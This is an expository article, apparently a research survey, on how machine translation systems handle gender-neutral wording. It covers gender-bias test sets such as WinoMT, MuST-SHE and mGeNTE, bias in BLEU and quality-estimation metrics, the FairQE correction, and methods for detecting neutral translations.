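Masculine output also takes translators time to correct. In *What the Harm?* (2024), 90 people corrected the gender in machine translations, and producing the feminine version took significantly more time and more edits than producing the masculine one. The experiment didn't cover neutral corrections, which would probably take even longer in many sentences because the editor has to think of a new phrase instead of changing a few endings. A system that already produced good neutral wording would save that work when the person's gender is unknown. If the source makes it clear that the person is a woman, though, the editor would have to change the neutral wording to the feminine.

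### Length, formality, vagueness and the word "person"

Extra length is the easiest drawback of neutral wording to measure. For GeNTE, professional translators rewrote 750 gendered Italian translations of English sentences without gender cues. According to *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, the average length rose about 9%, from 24.7 to 27.0 words. The English sentences averaged 25.7 words, so the neutral Italian was only slightly longer than the original. Two more words per sentence make little difference in a parliamentary report, but they could be a problem in a subtitle or on a button.

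The evidence on formality is weaker. GeNTE's survey respondents said they preferred neutral wording in formal situations, but the researchers didn't test whether it made ordinary conversation sound stiff. Since all the sentences came from official documents, respondents may have accepted phrases that they would find strange in a text message. How formal neutral wording sounds also depends on the technique. *Il personale docente* sounds official, but neutral wording can also be everyday Italian, as in *ho capito* ("I understood").

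Neutral wording makes some sentences vaguer, as when "people who were fishing" replaced "fishermen", but there is little evidence on how often this misleads readers. The survey respondents noticed and disliked wording that lost meaning, but they had the English next to it, and most readers of a translation don't see the original. A better test would give one group the gendered version and another the neutral one, then ask both about the facts, such as whether the people fishing did it for a living.

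The complaint that neutral texts repeat "person" too often is plausible, but the research described here hasn't tested it. The survey couldn't, because respondents judged separate sentences and repetition becomes annoying over a paragraph or a page. For example, "The residents asked the councillors to meet the shopkeepers" could become *Le persone residenti hanno chiesto alle persone elette in consiglio di incontrare le persone che gestiscono i negozi*, which uses *persone* three times. A more varied version could be *Chi risiede nel quartiere ha chiesto al consiglio di incontrare chi gestisce i negozi* ("Those who live in the neighbourhood asked the council to meet those who run the shops"). This is shorter and avoids *persona*, but it adds a neighbourhood and turns the councillors into the council.

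## Why do most test sets give neutral output no credit, and should they?

Most test sets give no credit for neutral wording because researchers built them to check whether a system picks the right gender, masculine or feminine. If a translation shows neither, the scoring program has nothing to compare. Withholding credit is fair when the source states the person's gender, but when it doesn't, neutral wording is more accurate and should earn credit as long as the translation keeps the rest of the meaning.

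### WinoMT reads the gender of one noun

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built WinoMT from two English test sets about working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman. After a system has translated the sentence, one program finds the word that corresponds to "doctor" and another reads its gender from its form. The main score is

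accuracy = sentences in which the occupation has the expected gender ÷ all sentences

Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 are about a man, 1,822 are about a woman and 240 are labelled "neutral". Under these labels, a neutral translation can be correct for only 6% of the set. Giving neutral output no credit on the other 94% is reasonable, because the English pronoun gives the person's gender and a neutral translation would lose it.

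However, the program that identifies gender can make errors with neutral nouns. When native speakers checked samples of its output, they agreed with it 87% of the time and with each other 90%. One cause of error was the French and Italian article *l'*, which helps translators neutralise nouns.

The 2019 results for Italian suggest that this matters. A system that always wrote the masculine would score about 47%, but the four commercial systems scored between 38.9% and 42.4%. Stereotyping alone shouldn't lower a score that much, because the set has equal numbers of stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences. Part of the shortfall probably comes from nouns that the program misread or couldn't read. The published scores don't show how many of those nouns were neutral.

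WinoMT also has no reference translations, so, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out, researchers can't use it to measure translation quality with the usual scores. A system that gets the doctor's gender right can do well on WinoMT even if it mistranslates everything else.

The lack of credit becomes a problem when researchers remove the gender cue, as Manna and colleagues did to measure the masculine default, because their measure counts only masculine and feminine nouns. Suppose one system translates 100 such sentences with 88 masculine and 12 feminine nouns, while another produces 44 masculine, 6 feminine and 50 neutral ones. Both have a masculine share of 88%, although the second assumed a gender without evidence half as often. The measure shows which gender a system prefers when it marks one, as its designers intended,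 but it can't show whether a system avoids marking gender.

### MuST-SHE skips what it can't match

MuST-SHE covers more kinds of words. In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) built it from TED talk sentences in which the human translator had turned at least one neutral English word into a masculine or feminine one. They also wrote a second version of each translation with the gender swapped. For "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", said by a woman, the correct Italian has *nata e cresciuta* and the swapped version has *nato e cresciuto*.

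Their first accuracy score was the share of labelled words that a system produced in the correct gender. One system translating into Italian matched 43.3% of the words in the correct version and 16.4% in the version with the genders swapped, so about 40% matched neither. This score gives a good neutral rewording no credit, the same as a wrong gender or gibberish.

Later that year, *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* replaced this score with two others, to separate words with the wrong gender from words that were simply different:

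coverage = labelled words produced in either gender ÷ all labelled words

gender accuracy = labelled words produced in the expected gender ÷ labelled words produced in either gender

For the Italian system above, coverage would be about 60% and gender accuracy about 73%. Neutral wording no longer counts against gender accuracy, but it can still change it. In an invented test with 100 labelled words, a system produces 49 in the right gender and 21 in the wrong one. The table shows what happens if 20 of those 70 words become neutral.

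| Output | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Gender accuracy | First accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 21 | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| 20 wrong words become neutral | 49 | 1 | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| 20 right words become neutral | 29 | 21 | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| 14 right and 6 wrong words become neutral | 35 | 15 | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Coverage is 50% in all three altered versions, while gender accuracy ranges from 58% to 98%. Accuracy changes with which words drop out of the count, and neutral wording gets no credit. If the 20 wrong words had been replaced with misspellings instead of neutral wording, the second row would be the same.

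Gender accuracy therefore already rewards a system for avoiding gender marking when it is likely to get the gender wrong. Such a system would score very well, and lower coverage would be the only sign of this. But low coverage can have other causes, so a researcher would have to read the output to find the reason.

### Marking systems on what they can't know

Whether a neutral translation deserves credit in MuST-SHE depends on the sentence. In 502 of the 1,062 Italian sentences, the text shows the person's gender, and a neutral translation would leave that out. In the other 560, the speakers talk about themselves and nothing in the text gives their gender, so the test takes the expected gender from information about the speaker.

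A system that receives only text can't determine the speaker's gender unless the sentence contains a cue. In the 2024 German version, described in *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), all 13 systems transcribed the speech and then translated the text. When speakers talked about themselves, the systems produced the expected gender in 65 to 87% of the scored words for men but only 39 to 68% for women. When the sentence contained a cue, the figures for women were 85 to 88%, slightly higher than for men.

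The gap between men and women is good evidence of a masculine default. But the scoring counts a masculine form as correct when it happens to match the speaker, while a neutral translation, which would be right for every speaker, only lowers coverage. The German sample is also small, with 73 labelled words in the self-reference group.

### Why word-overlap scores are no better

BLEU, the traditional score for machine translation, measures how many words and short word sequences the output shares with a reference translation. It penalises most rewording, though it isn't designed to judge gender. Suppose a man says "I felt really good" and the reference is *Je me suis senti vraiment bien*. The table compares a translation that wrongly marks the speaker as a woman with the neutral one described earlier.

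| Output | Single words matched | Pairs matched | Triples matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Je me suis sentie vraiment bien (feminine) | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Je me sentais vraiment bien (neutral) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The translation with the wrong gender scores better than the neutral one on every measure because it differs from the reference by only one letter. BLEU also penalizes the neutral translation for being one word shorter than the reference.

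A translation's score depends on the reference as well as the output. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025), an English-French test set, gives each sentence about an occupation three French references, one masculine, one feminine and one inclusive. Some of the English sentences contain no gender cue, so the source is identical for all three references and the system's translation should be too. The scores still differed. For the small model Gemma2-2B, BLEU was 41.3 against the masculine references, 36.7 against the feminine and 35.2 against the inclusive ones.

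COMET, a learned score that compares meanings as well as words, gave 89.4, 88.3 and 85.8. It is less sensitive to differences such as that between *chirurgien* and *chirurgienne* ("surgeon"). This makes it fairer, but Jourdan and colleagues note that it is also more likely to miss errors in gender agreement.

Across all the sentences and four models, mean BLEU was 47.2 for masculine, 44.2 for feminine and 38.4 for inclusive references. This larger gap partly reflects the models' failure to translate the singular "they", so it doesn't measure scoring bias alone. The inclusive references also use *iel* and forms such as *un.e ingénieur.e* ("an engineer") instead of rewording in standard French. The results show that a reference with only one type of gender wording favours output with the same type, but they don't show how much the score would drop for an ordinary epicene noun.

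Adding a single neutral reference would help only a little, because translators rarely agree on a neutral wording.

BLEU is also too coarse to show progress on gender. In the 2020 speech translation experiments, separate systems for male and female speakers greatly improved gender accuracy, but BLEU for Italian rose only from 27.5 to 27.8. The labelled words made up less than 3% of the text.

### Learned metrics favour gendered wording

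Quality estimation models score a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. They are usually trained on human ratings. Developers use the scores to choose training data and to pick the best of several candidate translations, so any bias in the scores can affect what translation systems learn to write.

In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 such metrics on professional translations of English sentences without gender cues. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher than the feminine one, although the two differed only in gendered words. On mGeNTE, a multilingual extension of the GeNTE test set, all the metrics except the MetricX models and Mistral 7B scored gendered translations significantly higher than neutral ones.

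Mistral appears fair mostly because it often fails to distinguish correct gender from incorrect gender. When the preceding sentence gave the person's gender, it gave the right and wrong versions the same score in 85% of cases. The larger MetricX model was better at telling them apart, with a 12% error rate on sentences that contained a gender cue.

The score differences are usually a few percent, but they can affect which translations pass a filter. With one widely used metric, a cut-off of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine Italian translations and only 63% of the feminine ones. Both sets were correct, since the English didn't give the person's gender. Filtering training data this way would increase its share of masculine translations.

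Zaranis and colleagues also had TowerInstruct generate 50 candidates per sentence and used a metric to pick the best. Overall quality improved, but with CometKiwi 22 the excess of masculine over feminine forms grew slightly, from 45.7 to 46.8 on their measure. With a larger and less biased metric from the same family, it fell to 43.5. Both changes are small compared with the existing imbalance.

Giving a metric more context doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Adding a translated version of the preceding sentence cut CometKiwi 22's error rate from 28% to 19%, but nearly all of the improvement was on sentences about men. With the added context, the metric made 6.7 times as many errors on sentences about women as on sentences about men.

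The evidence of bias is clearer for feminine wording than for neutral wording. A feminine translation differs from the masculine one only in its gendered words, but a neutral translation may restructure the sentence, which sometimes makes it vaguer or clumsier. Neutral translations could therefore deserve part of their lower score. But professional translators wrote these versions for sentences where neutral wording was appropriate, so a metric that consistently ranks them lower is a poor guide to what a system should produce.

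### What FairQE corrects

*FairQE* is an attempt to reduce this bias without training a new metric. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, combined an existing metric with a large language model, GPT-4.1-mini, that does most of the extra work:

1. The language model looks for gender cues in the source and the matching words in the translation.
2. It writes versions of the translation in the other genders, including a neutral one where possible.
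3. The existing metric scores the original and each new version.
4. The language model gives its own score, with instructions to ignore gender differences that the source doesn't settle.
5. A formula combines the two scores and relies more on the language model when the metric's scores vary more between versions.

For a sentence without a gender cue, the bias *b* is the highest of the metric's scores minus the lowest. The weight given to the language model is

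w = 5b ÷ (1 + 5b)

and the final score is w × the language model's score + (1 − w) × the metric's score. Suppose the metric gives the masculine version 0.80, the feminine 0.76 and the neutral 0.74. Then *b* is 0.06 and *w* is about 0.23. If the language model gives the neutral version 0.95, its final score is about 0.79, almost level with the masculine version's original 0.80.

The table gives the results for Italian. A ratio below 1 means that the neutral or feminine translation scored lower on average.

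| Metric | Neutral ÷ gendered | Feminine ÷ masculine |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.944 | 0.926 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.974 | 0.978 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.971 | 0.982 |
| GEMBA-MQM (language model alone) | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| FairQE with CometKiwi 22 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| FairQE with MetricX 24 L | 0.988 | 0.988 |

*FairQE* brings feminine translations much closer to parity but does less for neutral ones. With CometKiwi 22, the neutral ratio rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.973 in Italian and from 0.9689 to 0.9693 in Spanish. The MetricX version did better, with ratios of 0.988 to 0.995 across Italian, German and Spanish. None of these ratios reached 1, even though Jang and colleagues want neutral translations to score higher than gendered ones when the source leaves gender open.

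*FairQE*'s design may explain some of this. The instructions for writing new versions allow only word-for-word substitutions, not paraphrase, so *il professore* can be replaced with *l'insegnante*, but a whole verb phrase can't be reworded. The language model is also instructed not to let a preference for neutral wording lower the scores of the other versions. *FairQE* is therefore mainly a method for equal treatment and shouldn't be expected to reward neutrality.

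It can also miss the masculine generic. For a Spanish sentence about "adventurers", the language model found a gender cue when the translation was the feminine *aventureras* but not when it was the masculine *aventureros*, which it treated as if it had no gender to check. The correction therefore overshot, raising the feminine score from 0.75 to 0.84 while the masculine score stayed at 0.76.

Improving fairness didn't reduce general accuracy, at least in German. Averaged over several measures, agreement with human ratings was 0.812 with *FairQE*, compared with 0.743 for CometKiwi 22 alone. The language model alone reached 0.830, but it was more biased against feminine translations.

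### The case for a third option

Savoldi and colleagues found neutral rewordings among the words that MuST-SHE had skipped, and called for tests that include neutral wording as a "third viable direction" beside the masculine and feminine. They argued that neutral wording suits some situations and is preferable in others, particularly when the alternative is a masculine generic or an unsupported assumption about gender.

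The argument for giving neutral output credit is strong when the source sentence has no gender cues. Nothing in "The doctor called me back" gives the doctor's gender, so a system that picks one can be right only by luck, while neutral wording fits whatever the doctor's gender is. A test that expects the masculine or the feminine therefore partly measures luck, and a system that always guessed the masculine would do well on any test set containing mostly men.

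Scores also influence what developers build. If neutral output gets no credit in gender tests and lowers general quality scores, a developer who improves a system's neutral wording will appear to have made the system worse. That would be bad even if one accepts the masculine generic, because users who ask for neutral wording need systems that can produce it.

A test can measure how often a system leaves gender open without counting every masculine generic as an error.

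### Three ways to cheat or fail

The obvious objection to giving credit for neutral output is that a system could avoid every decision about gender. For example, a test might have 100 sentences, 25 about men and 25 about women, all with a gender cue, and 50 without one. If the test gave credit for either the correct gender or any neutral translation, a system that was always neutral would get full credit.

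| System | Right gender, 50 sentences with a cue | Neutral, 50 sentences without a cue | Total under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Always masculine | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Tries to follow the source | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The third system uses the wrong gender in the remaining 10 sentences with a cue. It is the only one that responds to the source, yet the always-neutral system scores higher. If neutral wording earns credit only when there is no cue, the always-neutral system drops to 50 and the third system comes first with 70. A single total is still ambiguous, because a system that handles every cue correctly and never neutralises would also score 50. A fair test therefore needs sentences with and without a cue and a separate score for each, which newer test sets such as GeNTE allow.

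To decide which sentences contain a gender cue, test designers must also decide how much text the system receives. A neutral translation can deserve full credit if the system receives only a single sentence, but not if it receives the whole talk and the cue is elsewhere in it.

When the source states gender, a neutral translation omits a fact, but the wrong gender is worse because it states something false. Any partial credit for the neutral version, such as half a point, is arbitrary because the omission might matter a great deal in a medical record and hardly at all in a list of conference speakers. Counting correct, neutral and wrong-gender translations separately is more useful because it lets readers decide how much each matters.

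Vagueness is the hardest problem to solve. "The professor must answer" could become *Bisogna rispondere* ("It is necessary to answer"), which is neutral but no longer mentions the professor. If a test checked only for gender marking, even an empty translation would count as neutral, and the easiest way to improve would be to leave out mentions of people.

A test therefore has to check meaning as well as neutrality. Existing quality metrics aren't reliable enough to do this alone, because they tend to give neutral wording lower scores. Suppose a test accepted translations that scored at least 0.80, and a good gendered translation scored 0.82. If its neutral equivalent scored 3.1% less, CometKiwi 22's average difference in Italian, it would get 0.795 and fail. People who know both languages need to judge at least a sample of the translations, and any automatic cut-off should first be tried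 on neutral translations they have already accepted.

Finally, the test has to judge everything in the translation that refers to the person. In *L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere*, a program that checks only the noun would miss the masculine *tenuto*. If a sentence mentions two people and gives the gender of only one, the test also needs a separate label for each person. The invented examples below show the results a fair test should give.

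| English | Italian | Fair result |
|---|---|---|
| The professor must answer. | Il professore deve rispondere. | Gender without support |
| The professor must answer. | L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere. | Still gendered |
| The professor must answer. | Bisogna rispondere. | Neutral, but meaning lost |
| The professor must answer. | L'insegnante deve rispondere. | Full credit |
| The professor forgot her keys. | L'insegnante ha dimenticato le chiavi. | Gender lost |
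| The professor forgot her keys. | Il professore ha dimenticato le chiavi. | Wrong gender |
| The professor forgot her keys. | La professoressa ha dimenticato le chiavi. | Full credit |

Even the fourth row needs some judgement, because *insegnante* means "teacher" and is less specific than "professor". That hardly matters in a sentence about school staff, but it could be a mistranslation in one about university ranks. Test designers should settle such cases in the scoring instructions, or two careful judges could score the same translation differently.

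## How is a test set built that rewards neutral wording only where it fits?

GeNTE, an English-to-Italian test set, has two kinds of sentence, so that a system gets credit for neutral wording only where it fits. In 750 sentences (Set-N, for neutral), the English doesn't give a person's gender and the correct translation is neutral. The other 750 (Set-G, for gendered) do give it, and the correct translation keeps it. mGeNTE adds Spanish, German and Greek, with 1,500 sentences for each of the four language pairs. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, publishes mGeNTE under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution.

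### Choosing the sentences

The sentences come from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches and their official translations. Most guidelines on neutral wording deal with this kind of institutional language, and the speeches often mention people without giving their gender.

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* uses text patterns to search Europarl. The patterns for Set-G match gender cues such as "sister", "Mrs" and "him". Those for Set-N match words such as "you", "citizens" and "went", which show no gender in English but usually lead to a gendered word in Italian. Other patterns match masculine generics such as "chairman" and "layman".

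People then checked which half each sentence belonged in, because patterns alone can misclassify a sentence. "It is up to an accused employer to prove his innocence" contains "his" but is about any employer, so it went into Set-N. A sentence thanking Commissioner Byrne for his cooperation went into Set-G because "his" refers to a particular man.

In Europarl, 97.2% of the selected sentences had a gendered Italian translation, which could serve as the gendered reference, but the researchers had to commission the neutral ones. They had searched for words that usually become gendered, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate for the Parliament as a whole.

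### One treatment per sentence

Many sentences mention people who need different treatment. In "Mr Skinner thanked the interpreters", an invented example, a translator into Italian should keep Skinner's gender and leave the interpreters' open. The researchers edited 203 entries so that everyone in a sentence called for the same treatment. Each sentence could then have a single label, which makes scoring much simpler.

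This editing also makes the test easier than real translation. The earlier example about a professor needed a masculine noun for the professor and a neutral verb for the speaker, and GeNTE leaves out such mixed sentences. A system that treats gender the same way throughout a sentence will therefore do better on GeNTE than on ordinary text.

Sentences with clear gender cues were scarce, especially ones about women. To fill Set-G, the researchers copied entries and swapped the gender, which added 247 feminine and 126 masculine sentences. Half of Set-G is now about women, so a system that always writes the masculine can get only half of it right. Nearly half of the 750 sentences are swapped copies, so Set-G is less varied than 750 original sentences would be.

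The researchers also fixed errors in 89 entries. In another 70, they replaced "rapporteur", the Parliament's word for a member who presents a report, with words such as "delegate" and "spokesperson". "Rapporteur" was the most frequent noun with a gendered translation, and a system that had learned one neutral translation for it would have had an unfair advantage.

### Adding three languages

For mGeNTE, Savoldi and colleagues looked up GeNTE's sentences in the Spanish, German and Greek versions of Europarl. They dropped any sentence whose translation had no gendered word for a person, leaving 987 sentences shared by all four languages (409 in Set-N and 578 in Set-G). They found the rest separately for each language. Comparisons between languages are most reliable on the 987 shared sentences, because the other sentences may be harder in one language than in another.

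The new languages needed 621 to 702 edits each, about 60% of them to balance masculine and feminine. Language experts then marked every gendered word that refers to a person, including in the Italian translations. A second person repeated the work on 200 sentences per language. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means they marked exactly the same words.

| Gendered words | Italian | Spanish | German | Greek |
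|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-N | 2,141 | 1,974 | 1,331 | 1,691 |
| Set-G | 1,974 | 2,389 | 2,646 | 2,045 |

These counts roughly show how much a translator has to change. A Set-N sentence has on average 1.8 gendered words in German and 2.6 in Spanish, which fits the earlier point that German seldom marks gender on verbs or on adjectives after "be". The Italian figures are less certain because the original GeNTE paper has them nearly reversed, with 1,972 words in Set-N and 2,148 in Set-G. With either set of figures, Italian and Spanish have the most gendered words in Set-N.

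### Writing the neutral references

For each language, three professional translators wrote the neutral references by editing the existing gendered translations. Each took a share and changed only the wording that showed gender. The two references for a sentence therefore differ only in how they refer to people, so researchers can compare them without worrying about other differences in quality.

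This method probably also affects which techniques appear. A translator who edits a finished sentence will tend to replace a noun and leave the rest unchanged, while one who translates directly from the English might choose a different verb.

The Italian translators worked for 14 hours each, at about 45 neutral sentences an hour. That pace left little time to polish difficult sentences, so the final check by a linguist was important. The linguist read every neutral version, corrected masculine articles the translators had missed, and suggested wordings when they were stuck. For *deputato* ("deputy"), for example, the linguist proposed *persona deputata*, which is neutral but hardly natural Italian.

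All three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences, 100 from each half. Here is one Italian entry from each. The first sentence continues in the original.

| | Set-N | Set-G |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law… | I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance. |
| Gendered reference | I pensionati sono favorevoli a un rafforzamento del diritto penale… | Spero che il Commissario ora prometta di vigilare attentamente a tale riguardo. |
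| Translator 1 | Le persone pensionate sono favorevoli… | Spero che il membro della Commissione ora prometta… |
| Translator 2 | Chi percepisce una pensione è favorevole… | Spero che l'esponente della Commissione ora prometta… |
| Translator 3 | Le persone in pensione sono favorevoli… | Spero che il membro della Commissione ora prometta… |
| Correct treatment | Neutral | Masculine |

In the first entry, the neutral versions mean "pensioned people", "those who receive a pension" and "people in retirement", and all are correct. In the second, "he" shows that the Commissioner is a man, so the neutral versions ("the member of the Commission" and "the representative of the Commission") are wrong answers, which the researchers included for comparison.

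Some of these deliberately wrong answers aren't neutral. One Set-G sentence begins "It is true that we women are those who suffer most". Two of the Spanish translators wrote *las personas de género femenino* ("people of feminine gender"), and all three Greek translators did much the same. This avoids the word for "women" but still identifies the people as women. One of the Italian translators wrote "people like me", which removes the gender but also loses the claim that women suffer most. Set-N is therefore the better starting point for using mGeNTE to study how translators neutralise.

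### Why one neutral reference isn't enough

The three versions of each shared sentence were identical in only about 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. In Italian, another 8% were very similar, for instance with the same neutral words in a different order.

German has the fewest gendered words to change in Set-N, yet its translators agreed least often. Even a single noun can be reworded in several ways. To refer to the pensioners, the German translators wrote *die Menschen in Rente*, *die Personen im Ruhestand* and *pensionierte Menschen*, which all mean "retired people".

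Sometimes the versions also differ in meaning. One Set-N sentence begins "I, along with all my colleagues", and the gendered Italian is *Insieme a tutti i miei colleghi*. The translators replaced it with:

- *Insieme agli altri membri* ("together with the other members")
- *Insieme a ogni collega* ("together with every colleague")
- *Insieme a tutte le persone con cui lavoro* ("together with all the people I work with")

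The first suits a member of parliament, but the last could include assistants and interpreters. *Ogni collega* is the shortest and the closest to the English. If the first version were the only neutral reference, a program that compared wording would find almost no overlap with the second, although the second is arguably better.

The researchers measured this problem with BLEU, the word-overlap score, on the 100 shared Set-N sentences, using translator 1's neutral versions as the reference. Translator 2's neutral versions scored 76.9, translator 3's scored 76.1, and the original gendered translations scored 76.0. Scoring against this one reference would therefore barely distinguish translator 3's correct translations from the incorrect, gendered ones.

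Even three references don't include every correct neutral translation. For example, none of the three Italian translators used *chi è in pensione* ("those who are retired") for "pensioners", though it would be a good translation. The other 1,300 sentences in each language have only one neutral reference. The references are examples of correct answers, so a scoring method also has to accept neutral wordings that aren't among them.

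### What other test sets reward

Several other test sets include neutral or inclusive output. *Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) introduced INES, which tests translation from German into English. Of the test sets described earlier, the *Building Bridges* passages cover German and FairTranslate covers French.

| Test set | Languages | Size | What it credits or records | Includes cases where gender is right |
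|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeNTE and mGeNTE | English to Italian, Spanish, German and Greek | 1,500 sentences per language | Neutral wording in Set-N, correct gender in Set-G | Yes |
| INES | German to English | 162 sentences | Inclusive English terms | No |
| *Building Bridges* | English to German | 758 passages, 433 of them labelled | Form of one noun: masculine, feminine, neutral or with a gender star | No |
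| FairTranslate | English to French | 2,418 sentence pairs | Masculine, feminine or inclusive forms such as *un.e ingénieur.e* | Yes |

INES contains 48 pairs of English terms, such as "police officer" and "policeman". GPT-3.5 generated German sentences for them, and a linguist corrected these and cut them from 288 to 162. INES always counts the inclusive term as correct, so a system that never wrote "policeman" would score well regardless of the source. That does little harm in English, because "police officer" is accurate for a man too. In Italian, the same design would reward a system for leaving out that a founder or a professor is a woman.

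INES also ran into the problem of unexpected wording. A system might translate the German for "business person" as "entrepreneur", which is inclusive but not on the list. Savoldi and colleagues therefore proposed a score that only penalises the listed non-inclusive terms:

Inclusivity Index = 1 − (listed non-inclusive terms produced ÷ number of sentences)

This index credits "entrepreneur", but it gives a mistranslation the same credit. One system, AIRC, scored 66.7% on the index but 59.0% when people checked its output and excluded errors. Still, the index's ranking of the 13 systems was closer to the human judges' ranking than one based on the listed terms alone.

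*Building Bridges* provides more context than GeNTE, which has single sentences only. Its Wikipedia passages include two sentences before the one with the noun and one after it. But Lardelli and colleagues kept only passages about people of unknown or mixed gender, so the set can't show whether a system neutralises too much. It also has no reference translations, so someone with good German has to label the output of every new system by hand. The label covers only one noun, even if the passage mentions other people.

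FairTranslate has the most regular design. Jourdan and colleagues took 62 occupations, wrote 13 French sentences for each with help from GPT models, and translated all three gender versions of every sentence into English. In some sentences the gender cue comes late, which helps test whether a system can still use it.

It is a poor test of neutralisation, though. The researchers count inclusive translations by looking for inclusive pronouns, articles and endings, and they supply a dictionary of alternative forms so that *ul*, for example, can replace the pronoun *iel*. A translation that avoids gender in ordinary French would contain none of these forms. Neo-GATE, an English-to-Italian set with 841 entries, is also meant for neomorphemes.

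The WinoMT sentences that Manna and colleagues rewrote with "they" come close to the paired test proposed earlier. One example is "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". The team's later paper matches 1,582 such sentences with versions containing "he" and "she". With a neutral label added to the scoring and a check on the rest of the sentence, this material could show whether neutral wording becomes rarer when a gender cue appears. But these are template sentences about occupations, and "they" could also refer to both people or to someone known to be non-binary.

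Automatically generated translations would need careful checking, though they would be cheaper than hiring professionals. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic test sets, found invented words in GAMBIT+, which gives each English sentence two translations meant to differ only in the gender of an occupation. One of these words is a feminine form of "writer". For "nuclear power plant operator", both translations use the same made-up word, and the second just adds "(fem.)". The study gives examples but doesn't count how common they are. Neutral wording is rarer than feminine wording in the text that models learn from, so automatically written neutral references would need at least as much checking as feminine ones.

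### What parliamentary sentences leave out

The choice of Europarl affects which kinds of neutralisation mGeNTE tests. In Set-N, the gendered words are mostly masculine plurals for groups, such as the words for "citizens", "colleagues" and "everyone". A system can often neutralise these with a collective noun or a phrase with "people". Both suit a parliamentary speech, where a few extra words hardly matter.

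Conversation needs other techniques because people talk about how they felt, where they have been and what happened to them, and a participle or adjective often marks their gender. It may then be best to change the tense, as in *je me sentais bien*, or the verb, as in *non ho mai messo piede lì*. Set-N includes some gendered verbs, since the researchers searched for words such as "went", but formal speeches contain few conversational sentences like these. A system could therefore do well on mGeNTE and still write *sono stanco* ("I'm tired", said by a man) for a user whose gender is unknown.

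mGeNTE also doesn't cover French, where changing the tense is especially useful, or Polish, where neutral past tenses are hard to find. Its results for four languages can't simply be extended to these.

Another weakness is that a short list of English words would sort most of the sentences into the correct half. Set-G sentences contain words such as "he", "Mrs" or "sister", while Set-N sentences have no such cues apart from masculine generics like the accused employer's "his". In ordinary text, the cue may be several sentences away, and Savoldi and colleagues acknowledge that single sentences can't test such cases.

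MuST-SHE could supply some of the missing conversational material. Translators could write neutral versions of the Italian sentences in which people talk about themselves without a gender cue, so that a system that receives only the text would get credit for neutral wording. The test would also need the surrounding sentences so that scorers could check tense changes in context.

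## How can a program tell whether a translation is neutral?

The most accurate method so far is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to label another system's output. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations when labeling them as gendered or neutral. Researchers earlier tried comparing outputs with reference translations, which hardly worked, and training a classifier, which worked fairly well but only for Italian. None of these methods measures whether a neutral translation is a good one.

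### Comparing the output with two references

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* first tried the simplest method. A program scores the output against GeNTE's gendered and neutral references with a standard metric such as BLEU, then labels it gendered or neutral depending on which reference it scores better against.

The researchers tested this on the 200 sentences that all three translators had neutralised. They ran the sentences through DeepL and Amazon Translate, and all except one of the 100 that called for neutral wording came out gendered. They therefore created neutral outputs by pasting the translators' neutral wording into the machine translations, which changed about 12% of the words.

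All seven metrics tested gave gendered outputs a better score against gendered references than against neutral ones, as they should. But four of them (chrF, BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT) also gave neutral outputs a better score against the gendered references. The last three compare meanings, and *i cittadini* ("the citizens") means nearly the same as *la cittadinanza* ("the citizenry"), so they barely register the difference in gender marking.

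That left BLEU, METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems, and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Piergentili gives recomputed results for single sentences:

| Metric | Gendered outputs recognised | Neutral outputs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 92–93% | 52–53% |
| TER | 90–92% | 65–66% |
| METEOR | 95% | 41–43% |

Tossing a coin would recognise 50% of the neutral outputs. Failures typically occur when a correct neutral translation is worded differently from the neutral reference. In the earlier example about colleagues, the neutral *Insieme a ogni collega* shares two words with the gendered *Insieme a tutti i miei colleghi* but only one with the neutral *Insieme agli altri membri*, so counting shared words would place it closer to the gendered reference.

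Even a better metric would need two references for every sentence, so this method can't check new text.

### Training a classifier

The same researchers then trained a classifier that reads only the Italian sentence and labels it gendered or neutral. It needed many labelled examples, and there was hardly any neutral Italian text to collect them from, so the researchers generated their own:

1. They wrote about 200 sets of three expressions, such as *il vicinato*, *i vicini* and *le vicine* (neutral, masculine and feminine for "the neighbours"), and expanded them to about 800 by varying the number and the article.
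2. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences that were identical except for these expressions, about 60,000 in total.
3. Because these sentences were simple and repetitive, GPT-3.5 rewrote them with more context and variety, which added about 320,000.

From a sample of 100 rewritten sentences, Piergentili estimates that the rewriting introduced errors in the gender forms of about 40%. The researchers kept the flawed sentences anyway for their variety, and used the data to train UmBERTo, an Italian language model.

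On the same test sentences, the classifier was right for 89.8% of the DeepL outputs and 87.2% of the Amazon ones, compared with about 78% for the reference-based metric TER. It recognised 87 to 89% of the neutral outputs.

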